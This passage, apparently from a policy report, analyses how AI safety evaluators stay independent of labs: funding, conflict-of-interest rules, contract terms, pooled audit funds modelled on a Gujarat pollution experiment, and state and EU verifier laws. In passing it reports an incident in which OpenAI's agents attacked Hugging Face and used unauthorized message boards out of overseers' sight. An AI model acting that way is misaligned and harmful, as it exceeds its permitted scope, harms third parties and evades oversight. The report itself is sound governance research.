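Capture would mean that the group had come to serve Anthropic, and showing that donors share an outlook doesn't establish that. The writer says that capture begins when funding weakens a group's capacity to produce findings that threaten its funder, even if the group never needs to use that capacity, but this describes dependence.

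The causation may also run the other way. A reader replied that Anthropic hired people who already held these views, so the agreement began before the shares were worth much. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* similarly traces part of the labs' agenda to a philosophy of existential risk, which it says later spread to universities. If shared beliefs produced both the company and the donations, replacing Anthropic's shares with other assets would change little, and the field could still be too narrow.

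Kalkar and colleagues also warn of "industry and ideological capture". They argue that current plans for independent evaluators concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday uses of AI. Some of them belong to organizations that could win work if the plans became broader, but anyone can check their description of the plans against the bills.

The writer's argument has the merit of making predictions for the following five years:

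- Money from Anthropic shares will become a dominant part of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, perhaps more than 40%.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's average.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from government or other sources outside the industry.

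The writer would accept being wrong if most of the funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The 40% prediction is about where the money comes from, which is a condition for narrower research but not evidence of it. The prediction and the test for its being wrong could also both be met, since Anthropic's shares could supply 45% of the money while non-industry sources supplied 55%. The writer made the prediction without current figures, and many donors don't publish how much they give.

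The prediction about METR is almost impossible to disprove because it makes an exception for outside money. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from frontier lab staff, so that exception could cover nearly any growth in its budget.

The prediction about binding limits is the most useful because it links a group's recommendations to its later funding. To test it, someone should list the groups now and record what each has recommended, before anyone knows which will grow. Comparing groups of similar size and age would make the test more convincing, though slow growth could still have other causes, such as weak management or doubts about a group's methods.

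### Studies that nobody began

All these comparisons rely on existing work. If a researcher drops an idea because it might annoy a lab, there is no paper to count and no funding to trace.

Suppose that a fraction *u* of the studies a field could do would displease a lab, and that researchers drop a fraction *q* of those before starting. The share of published studies that displease the lab is then

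published share = u(1 − q) / (1 − uq)

Three very different fields can look identical to a reader:

| Possible studies that would displease the lab | Fraction of these that researchers drop | Published studies that displease the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | None | 37.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 37.5% |

Every published study in all three fields could be accurate, and a reader still couldn't tell the fields apart without knowing *u*, which nobody knows.

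Companies had to submit antidepressant trials to regulators, so regulators' files revealed trials that journals never published. The files could not reveal trials that companies chose not to run. AI safety has no comparable records, so researchers have to ask people what research they gave up. Longpre and colleagues reported that fear of account suspensions had led some researchers to choose milder subjects. This is the most direct evidence that dependence on access changes what researchers study, but it comes mainly from informal conversations.

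In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), some experts doubted that industry research is neutral. One called it "very problematic" that people assume labs know best because they have the best scientists. These opinions don't measure bias. It would be more useful to ask each researcher which project they last dropped, when and why.

### A blind test

An experiment could at least show whether a lab's name changes how evaluators judge the same evidence. It would not need unreleased models or the lab's cooperation:

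1. Researchers run released models from Lab A and several rivals through the same safety tests and save the records.
2. They recruit 30 evaluators with ties to Lab A and 30 with no lab ties, matched by experience. They define a tie in advance, for example money, special access, shares or a job there in the past three years.
3. Each evaluator rates the records from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very serious). A random half of the records name the company, and the other half don't.
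4. Each evaluator also writes a short summary of every record. Readers who know neither the writer nor the company rate how serious the summary sounds.

Suppose the average ratings for Lab A's models came out like this:

| Evaluators | Name hidden | Name shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties to Lab A | 6.0 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| Without lab ties | 6.6 | 6.5 | −0.1 |

The evaluators with ties are more lenient even when they don't know whose model they are judging. That gap of 0.6 can't come from loyalty to Lab A and may reflect different training or beliefs. The effect of the name is the difference between the two changes:

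−0.8 − (−0.1) = −0.7

If the change varies by about one point between evaluators, the margin of error with 30 people in each group is about half a point, so an effect of 0.7 would exceed it. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues used for human researchers, two days' work by 60 people would cost $144,000, about half the yearly cost of one of Millrace's posts.

The researchers could use the summaries to test for softened language. If evaluators with ties rated a failure 7 but described it as if it were a 4, mainly when they saw Lab A's name, they would be softening their words without changing their findings. Blinding can't test the choice of topics in the same way. The researchers could instead ask evaluators to choose five of 20 proposed studies, name Lab A in half the lists, and check whether evaluators who see the name choose fewer of the studies that could be awkward for the lab.

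Some evaluators might recognize a model from its style, so the researchers should ask them to guess the company and should separately analyze the ratings from those who guess correctly. Evaluators with ties to the company might have good reasons for a lower rating, such as knowing about a safeguard that the records don't show. Asking for a written reason with each rating would help to distinguish ratings based on such knowledge from ratings based on loyalty.

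A university would be a better host than a safety nonprofit. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, nonprofits and companies often lack the formal ethics review that research on people requires, which discourages them from doing it. A university would also find it easier to recruit evaluators without lab ties, who may be scarce. Gnewuch and colleagues cite a finding that 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

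The participants would know they were being studied, and no grant or access would depend on their answers, so they would probably be more careful to be fair than in their ordinary work. A clear effect under these conditions would be strong evidence of bias, but finding no effect would not show that evaluators resist the pressure when their next project depends on the lab.

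## What can a safety group do by itself to stay independent?

A safety group can refuse some kinds of money, keep staff off assessments in which they have a stake, and insist on certain terms before it enters a lab. It can do the first two without anyone's permission. But each rule shuts out some donors, recruits or projects, and groups differ in which losses they accept.

### What groups accept and refuse

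| Group | What it takes from labs | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Model access and free tokens | Payment from AI companies; donations from frontier lab employees |
| AI Now Institute | No money | Donations from any company |
| Epoch AI | Fees for commissioned work | No stated type of donor or client |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Pay that depends on results; other grants or investments from companies it evaluates |

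METR and Apollo both assess models inside labs, but they have opposite rules on payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries, and that clients should pay market value until a better system exists. Charging market value avoids subsidizing the lab with a discount or accepting a generous fee that could reward a friendly evaluator. Apollo also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. It published these rules two months before announcing that it was becoming a company with venture investors. The rules stop labs from investing in Apollo, but they don't mention Apollo investors who also own shares in a lab.

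METR refuses payment from the labs, so its donors cover the cost of its work. If the six METR researchers at Anthropic stayed for a year and cost $275,000 each, the average used for Millrace, donors would pay $1.65 million for work that benefits one of the world's richest companies. But no lab can threaten to cut METR's income. METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the reports they affect.

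METR could probably now afford to end its exception for free tokens. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth, equal to 0.6% of the $71 million in new commitments that METR announced in August 2026. METR uses more in its ongoing research but doesn't publish how much. If it paid for tokens, it would no longer rely on a favor that a lab could withdraw, but it would still have to buy them from the same lab.

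AI Now has the simplest rule, which is to accept no corporate donations. Longterm Wiki's *AI Now Institute* (2026) reports that the institute has accepted none since mid-2022, a claim that an AI model checked against the institute's own statement. The rule is probably easier for AI Now to follow than it would be for METR, because research on the power of technology companies rarely requires access to an unreleased model.

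Epoch AI relies on disclosure, but it lists its clients without amounts and may leave out contracts under $30,000, so readers can't work out how much of its income comes from any one lab. The low end of the outside estimate of what OpenAI paid for FrontierMath would worry few people, while the high end would make OpenAI an important client. Publishing the amounts would show how much Epoch depends on each lab for income, but some clients might object.

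### What METR's ban on lab employees' gifts costs

METR used to accept gifts from lab staff who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding, according to a fundraising post by its founder under the name elizabethbarnes. METR's *Why donate?* page now excludes gifts "made by or at the direction of" frontier lab employees, so an employee can't get around the rule by asking a charitable fund to send the money.

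The old cap limits how much money the ban can cost METR. If lab staff had to provide less than half of the total, they had to give less than everyone else combined. With $71 million from other donors, METR could have accepted just under $71 million from lab staff. A 10% cap would have allowed $7.9 million.

The likely cost is much lower. Nobody knows how many of Anthropic's newly rich employees would donate shares to METR once they can, so the figures below are only illustrations.

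| Employees giving to METR | Average gift per year | Total gifts | Posts at $275,000 | Company match at one to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $50,000 | $1.25 million | 5 | $1.25 million |
| 50 | $100,000 | $5 million | 18 | $5 million |
| 125 | $200,000 | $25 million | 91 | $25 million |

The last column shows a separate loss. The match consists of company shares, so METR would presumably have to refuse it under its rule on company money even if it accepted gifts from employees again.

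Some of the money may reach METR anyway, since an employee can give to a pooled fund whose managers, rather than the employee, choose to support METR. The ban may also attract donors who want an evaluator without lab money. If METR would have received $5 million a year from employees, but gets back $1.5 million through pooled funds and gains $1 million from such donors, the net cost is $2.5 million a year, or nine posts.

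METR can probably afford to ban donations from lab employees, since its founder said that money limited hiring only "to some degree". A ban would be harder for a smaller group such as Millrace, which gets $1.2 million a year from forty individual donors. If half of that $1.2 million came from lab employees, Millrace would lose 10% of its budget.

The ban mainly protects METR from relying on a single share price and from the suspicion that it goes easy on its donors' employer. Avoiding that suspicion matters a great deal, because METR's reports are useful only if skeptics believe them. The ban does little to protect METR from pressure by a lab's managers, because they can't easily make dozens of employees stop giving anyway.

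### Shares, job moves and consulting

Rules on donations don't cover evaluators' own conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes rules for these, borrowed largely from financial auditing. The lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company under audit and should disclose indirect holdings, such as those in an index fund. Everyone else on the team should disclose any shares they hold in the company. People who move between auditors and labs should observe a cooling-off period. Auditors should keep assessments strictly separate from consulting and avoid relying on any one client for a large part of their income.

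The lead author, Miles Brundage, belongs to AVERI, which would be subject to such rules if it audited labs. Staff of METR, Apollo, Epoch and Transluce also contributed, though not all contributors endorse every claim. Their experience probably made the proposals more practical and may also have made them milder.

Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, published through the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the Forum as a network of independent evaluation organizations working in the public interest. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 prohibits payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also requires them to choose their own methods and measures of success, so that they don't merely confirm the tests a company has picked. The Forum recommends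 these terms as a baseline for contracts, but a lab can decline to sign them.

#### The price of banning shares

The ban on shares is hardest on people who used to work at a lab, who are often the best qualified. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell and did not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of the proceeds. Under a strict rule, someone in that position could not lead an assessment of OpenAI even if they wanted to sell.

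A pledge like hers reduces the conflict without removing it. In the earlier example, a researcher owns $2 million of Lab A's shares and writes a harsh report that lowers the price by 2%. If the researcher has pledged 80% of the shares, the personal loss falls from $40,000 to $8,000, but the charities due to receive the pledged shares lose $32,000, and the researcher presumably cares about them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for a field this small, in which recent lab employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone without ties to the lab leads the audit. If two of the three people at Millrace who can design the hardest tests held shares in Lab A, they could still write tests, but the third would have to lead every study of Lab A. The lead could become a front for the subcontractors. The paper recommends that lead auditors sign their findings, which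 has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead a reason to understand the work, though it doesn't prove that they did.

#### The price of cooling off

Suppose Millrace hires two people a year from Lab A, the lab it studies most, and bars each of them from assessing Lab A for two years. At any time, four of its sixteen staff can't work on those assessments. A one-year bar would reduce this to two. The barred employees could still assess other labs, provided they no longer hold shares in Lab A, since those shares might rise in value if a rival did badly.

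Delaying staff moves to labs is more expensive than delaying moves from them. If a lab offers $825,000, three times the Millrace average, an evaluator earning that average gives up $550,000 by waiting a year. Few people would accept that condition without higher pay, and California, where several of the labs are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from taking a new job. A group can still require staff to report job talks with a lab, and then immediately take them off assessments of that lab. This costs almost nothing, but it relies on people admitting that they are looking for a job.

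#### Advice and income

A safety group that advises a company may end up judging its own advice. METR has advised developers on their safety policies and also reviews their risk reports. Redwood Research advises Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A strict separation would require each group to choose between advising a company and auditing it. A group that gave up advising would lose a chance to prevent mistakes, and companies with little expertise of their own would lose help. Disclosure may be enough when the advice was general, but it seems too weak when an evaluator has to judge a safeguard it helped to design.

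A limit on income from one client would be hard for any commercial evaluator to meet. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the level at which a client threatens its independence. Brundage and colleagues note that AI may need a higher figure because there are so few frontier labs. Under a 15% limit, a firm with four labs as clients and $6 million in fees could earn at most $3.6 million from them and would have to earn the other $2.4 million elsewhere. Under a 10% limit, it could earn at most $2.4 million from the labs, so most of its income would have to come from companies that don't build frontier models.

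### Terms to settle before entering a lab

Contract terms need the lab's agreement, and the best time to ask for them is before the work starts, when neither side knows whether the findings will be embarrassing. METR has had disputes over what it could publish, and Reuters reported that labs wanted strict control over the text. Favorable terms on these points are much harder to win once an evaluator has spent weeks inside the lab.

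*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control over them. The lab would see each report first and could remove only a narrowly defined class of sensitive information, and it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. The terms that Apollo disclosed for its work at OpenAI are close to this. A lab gives up a lot by agreeing, since it can't know in advance what the evaluators will find. An evaluator without a reputation may lose the job by asking for these terms.

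A safety group can give a lab advance notice of a report without giving it a right to approve the report, so that the lab can correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues also propose recording the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final audit record with the auditor's answers. METR changed the emphasis and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers can't tell where. A short appendix listing each substantial change would take perhaps a day to write and might discourage a lab from making requests it would not want others to read.

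METR (2026) worked with OpenAI to find "mutually agreeable language" for describing what OpenAI had removed from the report, so the company had some say in how readers learned of its cuts. The two sides could instead agree at the start on three standard sentences: the lab removed nothing, it removed details that don't affect the conclusions, or it removed something important. The evaluator alone would then choose which one to print.

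A safety group can publish the terms of its agreements with labs so that readers can judge them for themselves. This also makes it harder for a lab to go from one evaluator to the next until it finds a lenient one. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. A common template would save both sides legal work, which matters most to small groups. But a group whose terms are public has less room to offer a lab a private concession in return for better access.

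Nearly everyone accepts that payment should not depend on results, and an honest evaluator loses nothing by following this rule. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is not enough, because an evaluator may still expect future work or access to depend on a favorable report. A contract that covered several assessments, and that the lab could not end early because of a finding, would weaken that expectation until the contract ran out, but the lab would have to commit to an evaluator it might come to dislike.

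### The lab can still say no

Judged by the test of need, control and substitutes, the groups' own rules do quite well on money and badly on access:

| Rule | Need | The lab's control | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse payment from labs | Falls for money, unchanged for access | Lab can't cut the budget | Donors replace fees |
| Refuse gifts from lab staff | Less reliance on the lab's share price | Little change | Fewer donors |
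| Limit income from one client | Falls | Threat to end a contract weakens | Group must find more clients |
| Ban shares, require cooling off | Unchanged | Less influence through staff's own interests | Fewer qualified staff |
| Keep editorial control | Unchanged | Lab loses control of the text, but not of entry | Unchanged |
| Publish donors and terms | Unchanged | Outsiders can see the pressure | Unchanged |

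Some rules that protect a group's independence also create other risks. If a ban on staff owning lab shares leaves only one person able to lead assessments of Lab A, the group's work on that company depends on that person staying. A small group would often do better to keep people with conflicts of interest off particular projects than to refuse to hire them.

None of these rules gives a group the right to see a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's promises them "when available and feasible". The company decides what is appropriate or feasible. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it did not yet have formal arrangements and access commitments from labs. It now has signed agreements, but some, like the eight-week one with Anthropic, expire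 unless the lab agrees to extend them.

Charnock and colleagues propose that when embedded evaluators request further information, a lab should either provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing. This would help a group that already has access to a lab, but a group without access has no contract to rely on.

If a lab refuses a safety group access to a model, the group could make the refusal public. Confidentiality rules can prevent this, and METR treats even its relationships with labs as potentially sensitive. A group could avoid this problem by publishing its request before it signs any non-disclosure agreement, then reporting the lab's answer on a fixed date. This might shame a lab that had promised openness, but it might also persuade the lab to choose a quieter evaluator, and the public would still know nothing more about the model.

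## Which protections need law or a shared institution?

A safety group can refuse a lab's money, but it can't make the lab pay for an assessor that someone else has chosen. Pooled payment would do that by having the assessed companies pay into a common fund that hires and pays the assessors. No frontier lab works under such a system yet, and the best evidence on it comes from Indian factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

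In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

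Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, assigned 233 of them at random to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
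2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

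Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, where auditors did not know that anyone might check their work.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. About six months after the last audit visits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction.

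In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference in accuracy remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other. The reform therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. The same firms reported more truthfully when the client did not choose and pay them, which is a reason to doubt any defense of an AI evaluator that relies on the integrity of its staff.

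The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because without re-checks a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment auditors could still win work through a reputation for leniency. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether companies would pay into a fund or try to control it.

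### Applying it to a handful of labs

Several things would have to be true before a similar system could work for AI.

Someone must be able to check the assessors. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure whether "this model is unlikely to sabotage its developer" was correct. If the lab had to keep its records, a second group could check parts of an assessment by rerunning a test or reading a random sample of the same transcripts. The fund could also give assessors a mixture of ordinary models and models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, then count the correct verdicts. The ordinary models are needed because an assessor paid only for finding flaws would have a reason to exaggerate. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical contract proposed by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something to see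 whether the monitor reports it.

There must also be enough qualified assessors. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to take part than the researchers needed. But METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* If only five groups are qualified, and three of them have advised Lab A or employ people who own its shares, the fund can choose only between the other two, and Lab A has a good idea of who is coming. A lottery might also send experts in reading chains of thought to a lab whose main problem is poor security.

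Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee select assessors by competence, then use rotation or competition where several qualify. Its members would serve fixed terms and withdraw from cases in which they had a conflict of interest. Choosing assessors this way is probably unavoidable in such a small field, but it gives up some of the protection of Gujarat's lottery because companies can lobby a committee. The committee could instead draw up a shortlist and choose from it at random.

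Raising the money should be relatively easy. An assessment would cost about $1.8 million if ten people worked on it for six months at the Millrace average of $275,000 a year each and used $400,000 worth of model time, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation. Assessing six labs twice a year would cost $21.3 million, and repeating a fifth of the assessments in full would raise the total to about $25.6 million. METR alone raised commitments of $71 million in six months.

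A pooled fund can replace the fee, but assessors would still need other things from the labs. METR wants early access and tokens for its own research, and some evaluators hope for lab jobs. Randomly assigning an assessor to Lab A in March loses much of its value if Lab A decides in April who can study its next model. The fund's rules would therefore have to cover access as well as money.

Finally, someone has to act on a bad report. Gujarat's plants presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It could even order a plant's electricity cut off. American agencies have no comparable routine for an AI model that fails an assessment. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the proposed AI Kill Switch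 Act would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. Without such a power, an honest report can influence a developer only through publicity, customers and the courts.

### Who would run the fund?

With only six companies paying, one large company might owe half the budget and could cripple the fund by paying late. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that the law require payment in advance and that the fund keep a reserve. Neither companies nor assessors would help govern the fund. A company could object to its assessor by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Part of the budget would pay for replication, incident response and retesting, which neither the companies nor the original assessors could veto.

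Proposals for such protections draw on several existing arrangements. The closest is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies. Those companies must fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget. But each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the PCAOB is a precedent for collecting money from an industry but a poor one for assigning assessors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Three former heads of the SEC had supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress had not adopted even that.

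Some companies voluntarily fund outside oversight or research. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, but the Board still relies on Meta for further funding. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and separate committees oversee its research and review the results. A similar fund for AI could start without a new law, but any lab could stop contributing after a report it disliked.

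### Access that a lab can't refuse

An assessor with a secure income still can't assess a model without access to it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, outsiders investigated "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", according to two experts quoted by Common Dreams. The experts added that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

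Politicians did little better when they asked for information themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to a Senate hearing on September 30, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley, quoted in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Representative Greg Casar asked the company for its logs, then complained in a second letter, published by his office, that it had not released them. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Companies are not legally required to comply with a letter from an individual member of Congress, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena.

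METR's president, Chris Painter, did appear at the hearing. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he told senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he urged companies and the federal government to share more about models' abilities, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents misbehave. He also warned that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems because agents do too much, too fast, for people to follow in detail.

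More disclosure would help outsiders who have no access. But a company that must publish an account of an incident still chooses the evidence for it, and OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR proved inadequate. METR was also negotiating access with labs that autumn, so Painter was discussing regulating companies whose cooperation his organization needed.

#### A duty to admit assessors

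In July, METR had published a fuller list of what investigators need, summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior, see complete transcripts or the environments in which agents acted, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For deeper investigations, METR suggested retraining models without particular parts of their data to see if the behavior disappeared. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but at OpenAI, METR got six days and could not run the main model. A law could give investigators a right to the access METR listed.

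The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent. It gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms. Researchers must show that their requests are "necessary for, and proportionate to" their research, and a platform can propose other data instead. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar procedure for AI, with an arbitrator to make binding decisions in disputes. They would also let assessors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This rule would be useful because a lab could not pass an assessment by withholding records.

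Legal authority doesn't guarantee useful data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditor asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an algorithm it used. The agency relied on an outside developer for the data and failed to supply it completely or on time. A government assessor could face the same problem if only the lab understands how it stores its training records.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the stronger power to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models took effect in August 2026. But the Commission decides when to use them, so a safety group still can't demand access on its own initiative.

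#### Investigating accidents

The experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and bring in outside specialists such as METR. They compared this to plane crash investigations. America's National Transportation Safety Board decides for itself how to investigate a crash, and can subpoena records and witnesses. It invites the manufacturer and the airline to supply technical staff, who know the aircraft best, but it controls the investigation and writes the conclusions. An AI board would need the lab's engineers for the same reason.

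| | Voluntary invitation | Duty to admit assessors | Compulsory incident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The lab | The law, on a schedule | The investigating body |
| What the lab can withhold | Anything | Only what an arbitrator allows | Little, if the body can compel evidence |
| Main weakness | The lab can decline next time | Too few assessors | It begins after the harm |

An accident board also has to learn that an accident has happened. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's models had been misbehaving for at least a week before the company realized they were behind the attack. An opinion article in Common Dreams therefore proposed mandatory incident reporting and independent evaluation before release. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* goes further and proposes a regulator like the one for nuclear power, which can inspect working plants and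 see proprietary information. Routine inspection might have found the unauthorized message boards that OpenAI's agents had used since May.

Compulsory investigation can conflict with liability. Hawley wants developers to pay for the damage their agents cause. This would give labs a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to tell their engineers to say as little as possible afterwards. Aviation deals with this partly by keeping the safety board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, while still letting victims sue and gather their own evidence. Congress should probably do the same for AI, so that witnesses speak frankly to investigators and victims can still be compensated.

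### What the current rules require

American states have begun to write rules for independent AI assessors. Most of these rules use the term "independent verification organization" for an expert body, usually licensed or officially approved, that checks whether an AI system meets stated criteria. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues for the American laws.

| Text | Status | What it requires on independence | Who chooses the assessor |
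|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; using a verifier is voluntary | Verifiers must demonstrate it to win state approval | The company, if it wants one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; registration by 2029 | Registration is the only duty Kalkar and colleagues list | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; yearly audits from 2028 | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies | No public body has the job of approving auditors |
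| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; voluntary | Evaluators must be independent, external and suitably qualified | The company |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Companies promise independent external auditors | The company |

None of these creates a common fund, so a company will usually pay the assessor it has chosen, unless the assessor covers its own costs, as METR does.

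Illinois has the strongest requirement, because it makes audits mandatory for large developers. Its phrase "financially independent" is hard to apply, however. A strict reading could exclude Apollo Research, which charges labs for its work, and perhaps METR, which takes free tokens. But if nobody who receives money from a lab can audit it, donors would have to pay for the required audits. A loose reading might require only that an auditor own no shares in the lab and have other clients. Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, would be an obvious test case. A pooled fund would avoid the problem, because auditors could be paid without taking a lab's money directly.

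In May, before Illinois passed its audit law, OpenAI withdrew its support for a bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from liability and instead endorsed mandatory third-party audits, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). So labs don't always resist mandatory audits. A large lab can afford them more easily than a small one, and a law that also binds its rivals puts it at less of a disadvantage than acting alone.

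Companies can use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they should have outside evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it relies on a search that the company itself conducts.

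The White House accord is the weakest protection. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at the hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Kalkar and colleagues think the accord could weaken independent verification by endorsing a system in which companies select and pay their own evaluators. Still, the accord gives critics a public promise to cite when a lab breaks it.

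### Licensing the verifiers

Several 2026 proposals would license the organizations that assess AI developers. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also provides for assessments twice a year, by verifiers licensed by the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. An Ohio bill would let the attorney general license organizations that are independent of the AI industry and revoke the licenses of any that lose their independence.

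Licensing keeps out unqualified verifiers, but it does much less to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, since Gujarat's auditors were certified too. Kalkar and colleagues cite credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first refused a top rating.

Suppose that five licensed verifiers each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that must accept one assigned verifier gets a wrong pass 20% of the time. If it can keep trying until somebody passes the model, the chance is

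1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

even though none of the five is corrupt. The real figure would be lower if verifiers tended to make the same mistakes, and higher if they competed to be lenient. Connecticut adds a reason to shop, because a company with a verified system can use the result as evidence in its favor in civil cases. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent shopping. A law could also require a company to disclose every verifier it had approached, including those it dropped.

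#### Who influences the licensor?

The labs could also gain influence over the body that issues the licenses. That body would need people who understand frontier models, and many of them have worked at labs or hope to. Kalkar and colleagues quote a Center for Democracy & Technology study that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and lab staff. Licensing staff with the same background might, in good faith, define good verification as whatever the labs already do.

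Labs can also exert influence through the law itself. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold. Ohio's bill would instead let each verifier choose which risks to assess, so verifiers could pick the easy ones.

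The usual remedy is to divide the work among separate bodies. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB. It could revoke accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Kalkar and colleagues would have different bodies write standards, certify evaluators, license verifiers and settle disputes. This would make it harder for a lab to influence the whole system, but most of these bodies don't exist, and they would all recruit from the same small group of experts.

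#### Depending on the government

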